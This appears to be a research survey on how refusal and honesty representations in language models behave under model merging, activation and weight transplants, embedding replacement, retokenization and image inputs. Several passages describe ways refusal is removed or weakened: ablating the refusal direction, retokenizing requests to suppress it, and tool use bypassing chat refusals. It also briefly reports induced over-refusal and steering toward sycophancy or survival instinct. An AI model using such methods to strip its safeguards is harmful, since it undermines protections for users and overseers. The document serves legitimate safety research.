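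How much refusal survives merging depends partly on how far training moved the weights. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B-IT to refuse harmful prompts and another to grade how harmful a medical prompt is. The refusal training changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as the grading training did. The average of the two copies refused 81.1% of adversarial prompts, compared with 88.0% for the refusal copy and 28.7% for the original model, so it kept 88% of the gain from refusal training.

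Choudhary and colleagues then repeated the refusal training with 9,000 examples instead of about 262,000, which produced far fewer large weight changes. The new refusal copy refused 77.0% of the prompts, but the averaged model refused only 58.8%, keeping 0.62 of the gain. They point out that this copy was also a weaker refuser before merging, so the size of the changes may not be the only cause. Still, a fair comparison of feed-forward and attention weights should account for how much training changed them as well as how many there are.

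Accuracy at grading harm fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9% in the merged models in the main experiment, and to below 1% with two of the four merging methods. Guessing among the four grades would score about 25%, so the merged models had probably stopped giving grades in the required form, at least in part. A model can keep refusing after it stops showing that it can tell degrees of harm apart, and scoring a transplant only on refusals of harmful prompts would miss that loss.

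### Is refusal separate from general ability?

Even if some weights contribute more to refusal than others, they may also affect many of the model's other behaviours. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the main directions of change in every weight matrix. If these directions were specific to safety, further training on harmful answers should affect them differently from training on maths.

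The main alignment directions seem to be ones along which any training has a large effect. When researchers kept only the part of a later update that lay along these directions, maths training improved maths more than with random directions, and harmful training made the model more harmful. They then trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples and removed the same directions from the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, while maths ability fell faster.

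In the aligned models, the updates from maths training and harmful training overlapped more with each other than the harmful update did with the alignment update. Repeating the tests one layer at a time revealed no layer that separated safety from general learning.

These tests cover only linear directions and measure general ability mainly through maths, so a more complicated separation could still exist. They are also consistent with the transplant results, because a layer can contribute disproportionately to refusal and still serve other functions. Zong and colleagues scored their hybrids only on refusal, so they cannot tell whether layers 8 to 11 also carry other things the donor learned. If those layers do, freezing them during later fine-tuning to protect refusal would also restrict what the model could learn.

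## Does refusal move when activations are copied instead of weights?

Copying activations can make a model refuse even though its weights stay the same, and in some matched pairs a single vector is enough. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a vector in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It is the difference between two averages of the residual stream h, one over harmful instructions and one over harmless ones:

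r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. The direction therefore passed both a sufficiency test and a necessity test, although each test was within a single model rather than between two. The most effective vector came from very different depths in different models, such as layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

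### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues point out that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. Zhao and others later found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026). Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A transplant could therefore give the recipient the donor's harm signal without making it refuse, if the recipient's later layers don't connect that signal to refusal.

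Refusal also seems to involve more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that influence refusal independently. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on one barely changed how the model represented another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Yet steering along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The proposed explanation is that a shared core of features produces refusal, while features specific to each kind shape its style.

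In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much these two kinds of refusal have in common. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained a question about something the model couldn't know (such as a fictional person), an unsafe request, and an answerable version of each. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the two refusal directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical.

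A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from activations also recognised refusals from ignorance with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A transplant that appears to move safety may therefore also move a broader tendency to decline. Researchers could check for this by asking the hybrid ordinary factual questions and counting the "I don't know" answers.

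Refusal may also be harder to induce than to remove. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) describes copying residual-stream states between two runs of the same model, one that refused and one that answered. Getting the model to answer took a more local change than restoring the refusal, an asymmetry like the one Sharma and Trivedi found between matched models.

### Safety neurons

A direction in the residual stream combines the output of many components, so it doesn't identify which of them to copy. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for individual feed-forward neurons. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then trained each one further to prefer harmless answers. The final version of each model was the donor, and the instruction-tuned version was the recipient.

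To score the neurons, they had one model answer a set of prompts and ran both models on the resulting text. The score of neuron i is the typical size of the difference between its activation in the donor, aᵢ, and in the recipient, bᵢ:

sᵢ = √(average over generated tokens of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

They then copied the activations of the highest-scoring neurons from the donor to the recipient for each token of a new answer. They ran the donor on the text so far and stored those activations, then ran the recipient on the same text with the activations in place and added its next token to the text. The donor's activations therefore reflected what the recipient had written so far, which activations copied only from the prompt could not do.

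Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, 3–6% of the total, gave the recipient more than 90% of the donor's safety score on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts. Copying those of the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect.

The safety score comes from a cost model, a separate network that gives lower scores to safer answers. The 90% figure is the hybrid's score divided by the donor's. For Gemma, the hybrid scored −12.6 and the donor −13.6, a ratio of 93%. But the recipient already scored −8.2 before the transplant, so the copy closed only 81% of the gap between recipient and donor. The table gives the fraction of this gap closed in each case, calculated from the published scores.

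| Recipient | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The effect is large throughout, but often well below 90%, especially for Gemma. Also, the cost model rates the safety of the whole answer, so a harmless reply that isn't a refusal can score well.

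The random control shows that the effect depends on which 20,000 neurons' activations are copied, but it doesn't show that the chosen neurons are specific to safety. Chen and colleagues chose the neurons whose activations differed most between the two models. Random neurons differ less, so copying their activations changes the recipient less.

Chen and colleagues also trained separate copies of the models to be more helpful, which affected many of the same neurons as safety training. They then copied the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from the helpful model into the safe one. In all three model families, the answers became more helpful and less safe. The reverse copy made the helpful model safer and less helpful. The two kinds of training therefore produced different patterns of activity in the same neurons.

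The training method also partly determined where the safety-relevant changes could be found. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, a light form of fine-tuning that multiplies activations by trained factors and leaves the original weights alone. They applied it only to the feed-forward layers. Copying every feed-forward activation would therefore have reproduced the donor exactly, since nothing else differed between the two models. Attention heads could pass the safety signal along, but the training could not have changed their weights. The experiment does show that a small share of the neurons is enough, and the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95% across five training runs with different random seeds.

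Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give a different result. Sun and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed feed-forward weights more, on average, than attention weights. It is therefore plausible that feed-forward neurons play a role in ordinary training too, but this finding concerns instruction following rather than safety.

### Copying one layer at a time

*Alignment is Localized* reports copying whole layers of activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model. The test used 80 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and measured the change in how strongly the base model favoured the preferred one. The gain was largest around layer 8, in the middle of the 16-layer network, and small near both ends.

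The small gain near the end is hard to reconcile with the claim that the middle layers contain the preference. Copying the last layer's activations at every token position leaves only the final normalisation and the unembedding to the recipient, so the hybrid should score almost the same as the donor. If the gain there is small, the donor itself hardly favours the preferred answers more than the base model does, and the peak in the middle comes from hybrids that score higher than the donor, which would not show where the donor's preference comes from.

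Layer 8 also stood out in a regression intended to support the result, but its coefficient was negative (−0.18), so larger differences between the two models at that layer were associated with smaller gains.

The other main finding is that alignment is low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of it. At layer 9, copying only the four main components of the donor's activations gave an average gain of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full copy. The paper is inconsistent about how much of the variance these components explain. Its text puts the share at about 15%, while its results table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. The result would be striking at 15%, but if the table is right, similar scores would be expected because the reduced copy was almost the same as the full one.

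The experiment covers one pair of small models and one dataset, and it measures preferences between written answers, not refusals. It is evidence that middle-layer activations can influence those preferences, but only weak evidence that refusal is located in the middle layers.

### Base models already refuse some requests

Transplant studies often use a base model as the recipient on the assumption that it has not learned to refuse. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this assumption in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), using Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each base model and its chat version 100 harmful instructions and counted answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

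Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the Qwen and Gemma base models made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. A direction calculated from the base model's own activations had a similar effect. The base models therefore already had a representation that could trigger refusal and the machinery to respond to it. Arditi and colleagues had also found that harmful prompts activate the chat model's refusal direction in base models.

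LLaMA 1 was different. Its base model gave short, blunt refusals, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a direction from the base model's activations often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Refusal in this base model also did not seem to depend on a single direction. In this pair, chat training may have created a new refusal mechanism instead of strengthening an existing one.

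The pretraining data may be one reason. LLaMA 1's data was collected before ChatGPT's release, while the newer models' data may include ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen2's data included synthetic text and instructions, which they suspected was also true of Qwen 1.5. A model pretrained on such data is not a reliable example of a network without safety training. But LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot answers in the data can't be the whole explanation.

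The prompt also affects refusal. In a follow-up test reported in the comments, Pythia 12B, a base model with publicly documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests under a plain prompt. It refused all of them under Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were incompetent. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than most transplants.

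The recipient's own refusals do not inflate the recovery fraction, but they suggest that even when the fraction is high, the transplant may have only activated a mechanism the recipient already had. This matters for the feed-forward grafts in Zong and colleagues' Llama pair, whose recipient was a base model. A useful comparison would be to give the unmodified recipient an assistant-style system prompt and count how many of the same refusals appear.

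### Refusal across unrelated models

Before copying activations between unrelated models, researchers need to know which layers correspond and how to translate activations between them. Most earlier methods paired each layer with one at a similar relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead learned the correspondence for 42 ordered pairs of models, drawn from seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

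Early layers in one model generally corresponded to early layers in the other, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers, and restricting it to a single counterpart made the translation worse. The correspondence also varied with the prompt. A finding about "layers 8 to 11" in one model therefore can't be carried over to another just by converting the layer numbers.

Neighbouring layers hold much of the same information because every layer adds to the same residual stream. A mixture of them may simply give a cleaner estimate, so the band does not prove that each function is spread over several layers.

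Sudakov and colleagues fitted the maps by matching activations on general instructions, without labels for which requests to refuse. An intervention on refusal still transferred between models, and better than with earlier maps. A probe for hallucinated answers transferred only modestly. Its average AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.66–0.69. Matching layers by relative depth gave 0.65–0.66, and guessing would give 0.5.

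Cristofano (2026) reports in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* that refusal has a similar make-up across eight pairs of models, most of them pairing different families. If that holds up, models may represent refusal through similar concepts even though its position and coordinates differ.

### Does refusal in chat carry over to tool use?

The experiments so far measured what models write, but models also act by calling tools, for example to place a trade or retrieve a medical record. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusal in chat carries over to such actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions, one in plain chat, one with tools available, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as requests for protected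 health data or trades that bypassed a required approval.

Their main measure takes the requests that the model refused in chat and gives the share that led to an unsafe call once tools were available. This keeps a model's general refusal rate from affecting the result.

The researchers then copied activations within each model. The refusal signal, measured by projection onto the refusal direction, was significantly weaker with tools in four of the five models. They restored the signal to its level in the matching chat prompt and checked whether the unsafe calls stopped.

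| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls that stopped when the signal was restored | Unsafe calls replaced by a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 90% | 3% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 34% | 6% |

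A weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models (AUC 0.76–0.86), but restoring the signal stopped only a minority of those calls in four of them. In Gemma, the exception, nearly all the calls that stopped did so because the model no longer used a tool, not because it made a safer call. The refusal direction seems to affect whether a model uses tools more than how safely it uses them.

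The experiment might underestimate the role of refusal representations because it may not have used the best directions. The selection rule picked layers 81–84% of the way through each network, deeper than any that Arditi and colleagues used, and only Command-R's direction passed their check for side effects on harmless prompts. Adding the direction at its natural strength made Qwen and Llama refuse some harmless chat requests but had almost no effect in Mistral or Gemma. Gupta and colleagues therefore reproduced the single-direction result only in part. The prompt wording changed along with tool availability, so the gap can't be attributed to the tools alone.

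The behavioural gap doesn't depend on the choice of direction, and it matters for every transplant scored only on text. Zong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues counted written refusals, and Chen and colleagues used a cost model to rate written answers. A hybrid could do well on these measures and still make unsafe tool calls. A test for this would give the donor, recipient and hybrid the same harmful requests with tools available, along with harmless tasks that need a tool. Without the harmless tasks, a hybrid that had stopped using tools altogether would look safe. Command-R had the lowest rate of unsafe calls in the ordinary tool setting, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

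## What happens to safety behaviour when the embeddings are replaced?

In the feed-forward and attention grafts that tested refusal, the recipient kept its own embedding table. That table is a natural place to cut a network because the later layers receive only its vectors, not the text itself. If refusal depended on the exact vectors used in safety training, a new table would remove refusal even with every other weight unchanged.

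The unembedding table at the output also holds one vector uₜ per token, and a token's score is the inner product of uₜ with the final residual stream h.

### Moving a vocabulary

Unrelated models split text into different tokens and use different internal coordinates, so copying one model's embedding table into another usually fails. The method in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Fernandes Neto, 2025) keeps the recipient's own vectors for tokens in both vocabularies. For each new token, it writes the donor's vector as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors for a few shared tokens, then applies the same weights to the recipient's vectors for those tokens.

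Suppose "specialist" is new to the recipient, and the other two words are shared:

| Token | Donor's vector | Recipient's vector |
|---|---|---|
| "expert" | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| "teacher" | (1, 0) | (0, 2, 1) |
| "specialist" | (0.3, 0.8) | to be built |

The method first picks "expert", whose inner product with the target, 0.8, is the largest of any anchor. That leaves (0.3, 0) unexplained, so it adds "teacher" with a weight of 0.3. The recipient's new vector is 0.8 × (1, 0, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 2, 1) = (0.8, 0.6, 1.1). The two models can have different numbers of dimensions because the method transfers only the weights. The result is useful if the two tables are roughly rotations of each other. In a real approximation with eight anchors, the vector for the Chinese word for "fluorine" drew on "fluoride" and "lithium", but also on the fragments "aa" and "ann".

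The content in this kind of transplant comes from the recipient's own vectors, so the transplant tests whether the recipient keeps its behaviour rather than whether it acquires the donor's. Goddard and Fernandes Neto used up to 64 anchors per token and measured general knowledge (MMLU) and grade-school maths.

| New vocabulary | Recipient | MMLU before and after | Maths before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
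| Llama 3 | Mistral NeMo 12B | 64.5, 62.2 | 55.9, 14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3 1B | 36.7, 36.4 | 6.8, 1.4 |
| Mistral NeMo | Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.0, 70.6 | 82.6, 78.0 |

Llama 3 puts up to three digits in one token, while the other two models give each digit its own token. Maths performance dropped sharply only in transplants between Llama 3 and one of the other two. A model can therefore keep most of its knowledge and still lose a skill that depends on how the input is split into tokens.

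The MMLU scores are weaker evidence than they look. In the Qwen-to-Llama transplant, the two vocabularies shared 86% of their tokens, and setting every new token's vector to zero also produced a score of 36.4. The new vectors evidently mattered little for the English questions. An English refusal test would have the same problem, since most of a harmful request would be encoded with unchanged vectors.

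Goddard and Fernandes Neto urge developers to check safety after a transplant but did not measure refusal. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used the method to put a Portuguese vocabulary of 49,000 tokens into three Qwen3 base models and evaluated the transplant on capability benchmarks.

Work on chat models comes closer to testing safety. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) added about 10,000 tokens per language to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for seven languages including Amharic and Burmese. They trained both embedding tables and the outermost four layers on ordinary text, then merged the layers with those of the original chat model. They also restored the original vectors for the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins. The adapted models consistently beat the original chat models on translated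 safety tests. But the tests covered truthfulness and hateful language, not refusal, and the training changed layers as well as embedding tables.

Another method adapts the base model to the new language, then adds the weight difference between the original chat and base models. *Chat Vector* (2023) reports that this improved responses in four of seven categories of safety prompts and left the other three about the same. The weight changes from chat training can therefore still improve safety behaviour after language training has altered the rest of the model. Again, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding tables.

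### What safety training does to the tables

Chat training seems to change embedding tables little. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) took 20,000 random tokens, computed the cosine similarity between every pair, and correlated these similarities across models. The correlation was close to 1 between each Llama 3 base model and its instruction-tuned version. Copying the tuned model's table into the base model would therefore probably transfer little of its refusal behaviour. But this measure would miss a change confined to a few chat markers, so it can't replace testing the swap.

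Correlations were also high between most models of different sizes within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, though not within Gemma 2. The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output tables, and for them only the output tables matched well. Lee and colleagues used this match to move steering vectors between models. They took the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens and fitted a matrix A that minimises

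Σₜ ‖A uₜ(source) − uₜ(target)‖²

They took a steering vector v from the source model and added αAv to the target's residual stream, where A is the map and α sets the strength. Fitting A used no activations, unlike fitting the stitching maps between residual streams.

The Llama 3 experiments used vectors for seven behaviours: refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals), survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems. The model was given questions with two possible answers and scored on the probability of choosing the one that showed the behaviour. Most vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models steered the 8-billion-parameter model about as well as its own vectors did. The GPT-2 experiments subtracted a toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts. Vectors from other model sizes mostly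 reduced toxicity about as much as the model's own. The results appear as curves and bars, so a more exact comparison isn't possible.

The refusal result is weak evidence about how the model handles harmful requests. One sample question asks whether there is a God, and the answer counted as refusal is that the model has no personal beliefs. Preferring that answer is quite different from declining to help with a crime.

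A moved vector can also work without using the components that produce the behaviour in the target model, because part of it may pass through the later layers unchanged and directly raise the scores of particular words. This explanation fits the GPT-2 toxicity vectors, which lay close to the unembedding vectors of swear words. It fits the Llama results less well, because the model had to choose between "(a)" and "(b)" and the researchers shuffled the order of the answers.

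### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

Researchers can also give a model unfamiliar input without changing its embedding table. A tokenizer normally splits a text in only one way, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. For example, researchers could instead split "reader" into "read" and "er", so that the model receives familiar vectors in an unfamiliar sequence.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested this on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. They trained two probes on the model's last-layer activations for prompts split into tokens in the normal way. One probe separated harmful from harmless requests, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics. They then applied both probes to the same requests split into tokens differently.

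| How the text was split | Harmful requests identified | Topic identified |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 100% | 76% |
| At random | 60% | 57% |
| In ways chosen to weaken refusal | 32% | 59% |

Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%, so much of the topic information survived. This may be partly because models combine the pieces of a split word into a single internal vector, as *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports. The refusal signal weakened more, and the splits chosen to weaken refusal reduced it further without losing any more topic information.

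Wolf and colleagues then reran 80 requests that the model had answered unsafely in this form, adding its refusal direction at layer 16 of 32. The model refused 79% of them and gave unsafe answers to 5%. A random vector of the same length produced no refusals. The later layers could still produce a refusal, but the unfamiliar tokens had not produced the activations that trigger one. Adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so this result doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm.

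Making the activations more like the usual ones did not repair refusal by itself. Training the model to respond consistently to harmless prompts split in different ways moved its last-layer activations for harmful prompts about three-quarters of the way back to normal. Yet under the splits chosen to weaken refusal, the probe identified only 21 of 63 harmful prompts, compared with 20 before training. Including harmful prompts in the training raised this to between 50 and 62, depending on the method. The activations need to recover along the directions that refusal uses, which may account for little of the total distance. Even then, the model may not answer safely. In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025), aligning activations for respelled text with those for standard English restored the probe's accuracy but not safe answers.

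### Images as a new set of embeddings

Vision-language models are a more drastic test because some of their input vectors need not match any row of the embedding table. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector maps them to the width of the language model's residual stream. The projected vectors then enter the language model alongside the text token embeddings.

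In older models, refusal hardly carried over from text to images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), Xu, Pang and colleagues collected 20,531 harmful images, generated a caption for each, and asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. Averaged over seven kinds of content, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful answer for 75% of captions but only 5% of images. Its underlying language model scored about the same on captions, so adding vision had not damaged refusal of text.

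At the layers where refusal of text arose, the activations for an image and its caption were not very similar. Adding the caption's average activation to the image's made the models safer, especially at those layers. But this also gives the model information from the caption, so it doesn't prove that the image's own activations contained enough to justify refusal.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, avoided this problem by taking a refusal direction from text and applying it to images without captions. They found that image activations as a group were shifted along this direction, whether or not the image was safe. To correct for the shift, they subtracted μ, the average activation for randomly coloured images. With d as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they then added a multiple of

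max(0, (h − μ) · d) d

to the residual stream at one layer. This strengthens the refusal signal only when the corrected activation already points towards refusal. The table gives the share of images that three models refused to caption.

| Model | Unsafe images, no steering | Unsafe images, steered | Safe images, steered | Safe images, steered without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 43% | 1% | 4% |
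| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68% | 7% | 99% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11% | 70% | 10% | 64% |

Steering also raised refusal of unsafe images from 14% to 79% in Qwen3-VL 8B and from 23% to 51% in Qwen3.5 9B, though Qwen3.5 9B lost 13 points on a test of general image understanding. The models' middle layers therefore separate safe from unsafe images along a direction learned from text, but the difference is usually too weak or too badly offset to cause refusal. *Steering to Say No* (2026) also reports that images contribute only weakly to refusal, and that steering methods built for text fail when the decision depends on the image.

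### Do text and images use the same safety neurons?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind refusal in ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They used probes to find candidates, then set each candidate to its average value on safe inputs and measured how much the probability of a refusal fell. They counted a neuron only if its effect stood out from those of 300 control neurons. They repeated the search twice, each time switching off the neurons they had already found, to reveal any backup neurons.

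The search used harmful and safe written requests for text. For images, it used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe pictures, each paired with the same neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. It found 48 to 130 neurons per model for text, but only 0 to 9 for images.

The next tests of the neurons used new material. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusal of directly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, from 92%, and refusal of the neutral instruction with a harmful image by 20 points, from 65%. Disabling the image neurons hardly affected refusal of harmful requests, and its effect on refusal of images ranged from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 24.

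Li and colleagues conclude that the text neurons are the dominant pathway for refusal. The 20-point fall is good evidence that images and text share part of the refusal mechanism, but about 70% of the refusals prompted by images remained. The two sets of neurons being compared also differ in size. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, there are 105 text neurons and only one image neuron.

They also argue that safety occupies about five directions for text and at least 50 for images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 50 image directions lowered refusal by 53 points, compared with 25 for random directions. Removing five text directions lowered it by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7. The text effect levelled off early, but it was too small for those directions to account for most refusal of text.

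### Familiar inputs or familiar representations?

Models can refuse harmful content that reaches them as image vectors instead of rows of the embedding table. In Li and colleagues' tests, models refused a neutral instruction paired with a harmful image 10% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. When the image instead showed the harmful request as written words, they refused 62% to 100% of the time. However, developers may have trained some of these models on harmful images, so the refusals don't prove that safety training on text carried over by itself.

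The steering experiments suggest that refusal depends on the activations in the middle layers. With both retokenized text and images, the model's later layers could produce a refusal once the activations lay far enough along the refusal direction, but a general resemblance to familiar activations was not enough.

No one has yet run the direct experiment, which would replace only the embedding tables of a safety-trained model, keep the chat markers fixed, and count refusals of harmful and harmless requests before and after. The requests would have to contain many of the new tokens, perhaps by being written in a language that the old vocabulary covers poorly. If refusals fell while the model still understood the requests, researchers could restore the refusal signal in the middle layers and see whether the refusals came back.

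## Does honesty move with representations or with circuits?

Honesty in a language model can mean representing whether a statement is true, saying what it represents as true, or keeping a correct answer when a user pushes for a wrong one. A model can do some of these and not others. For example, a model that tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia might represent the claim as false and assert it anyway, or it might have answered "Canberra" until the user objected.

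Transplants point to a different answer for each. The first moves with representations, because a direction that separates true from false statements in a base model works almost unchanged in its chat versions. Almost no transplants have tested the second. The third depends on a circuit, a small set of attention heads that base models already have and that chat training brings into use.

### A truth direction that survives chat training

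Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their chat versions on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They mainly used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the developers' instruct versions, and versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on example answers. At one middle layer, they calculated a truth direction t the same way as the refusal direction, by subtracting the average residual stream for false statements from the average for true ones.

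The inner product of t with a new statement's activations then serves as a probe for truth. For each of six topics, they calculated t from the other five and compared two probes on each chat model's activations, one from the chat model itself and one from its base model. The table gives the percentage of statements each probe classified correctly.

| Topic | Llama: own probe | Llama: base model's probe | Mistral: own probe | Mistral: base model's probe |
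|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish words | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

With the fine-tuned Llama included, the base model's probe did better than the chat model's own in 12 of 18 comparisons and was never more than 2.3 points worse. Its largest lead was 4.7 points, on Mistral. Du and colleagues left out the fine-tuned Mistral because probes on it did no better than guessing.

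Steering transferred equally well. The models saw four labelled examples and then had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" to a new statement. Adding t should turn "FALSE" into "TRUE", and subtracting it should do the reverse. If d is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" for false statements, and d′ is the same quantity after steering, the effect is

(d′ − d) / (1 − d)

so 1 means complete confidence in the opposite answer. Effects in the chat models ranged from 0.62 to 0.92. Replacing the chat model's own direction with the base model's changed them by at most 0.04.

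The probe shows that the information stays in the same place, and steering shows that the later layers use it to answer. But the models were labelling statements written by someone else, and had no reason to mislabel them. The result supports the first sense of honesty but provides little evidence about the claims a model makes itself.

Du and colleagues also copied activations between versions. They paired statements that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the false one, overwrote the residual stream at one token and layer with its value from the true one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Within each model, copying worked only at the city, the country and the last token. The maps of these effects correlated above 0.96 between base and chat versions in 27 of 28 comparisons. That figure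 somewhat overstates the similarity, because they set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing, which hides differences among the weaker positions.

Copying representations from the base model into a chat version almost always worked, but copying them in the other direction often failed. Evidently the chat model's later layers can still use the base model's representations, while the base model's later layers cannot use all of the chat model's. So the models share the truth direction, even though chat training changed how they represent facts.

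Finally, Du and colleagues compared confidence, which also differs between base and chat models. Some neurons in the final layer adjust how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens without changing which token is most likely. They identified ten of these neurons in each model, and at least eight were the same before and after chat training, so these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence.

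### The refusal direction changes more

The same researchers repeated the steering test with refusal directions taken separately from each model. They added a direction on 100 harmless prompts to cause refusals and removed it on 100 harmful prompts to prevent them. The table gives the percentage of answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase.

| Chat model | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: own direction added | Harmless: base model's added | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: own direction removed | Harmful: base model's removed |
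|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 1 | 100 | 85 | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 3 | 68 | 27 | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 2 | 75 | 9 | 98 | 0 | 87 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. That fits the Llama instruct model and Gemma but fits Qwen less well, since removing the base model's direction cut Qwen's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing Qwen's own direction did. Kissane and colleagues had already succeeded with the opposite transfer, from chat model to base model, in Qwen and Gemma.

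The contrast between 85% and 8% in the two Llama models is hard to explain. Du and colleagues suggest that preference training made the instruct model less inclined to refuse. But different developers trained the two models separately from the same base, so anything in either training recipe could be responsible. The models' refusal directions are still related. The fine-tuned model's direction made the instruct model refuse 98% of harmless prompts, and removing that direction from the instruct model cut its refusals of harmful prompts to 36%. The two rounds of chat training seem to have produced similar directions that don't match the base model's.

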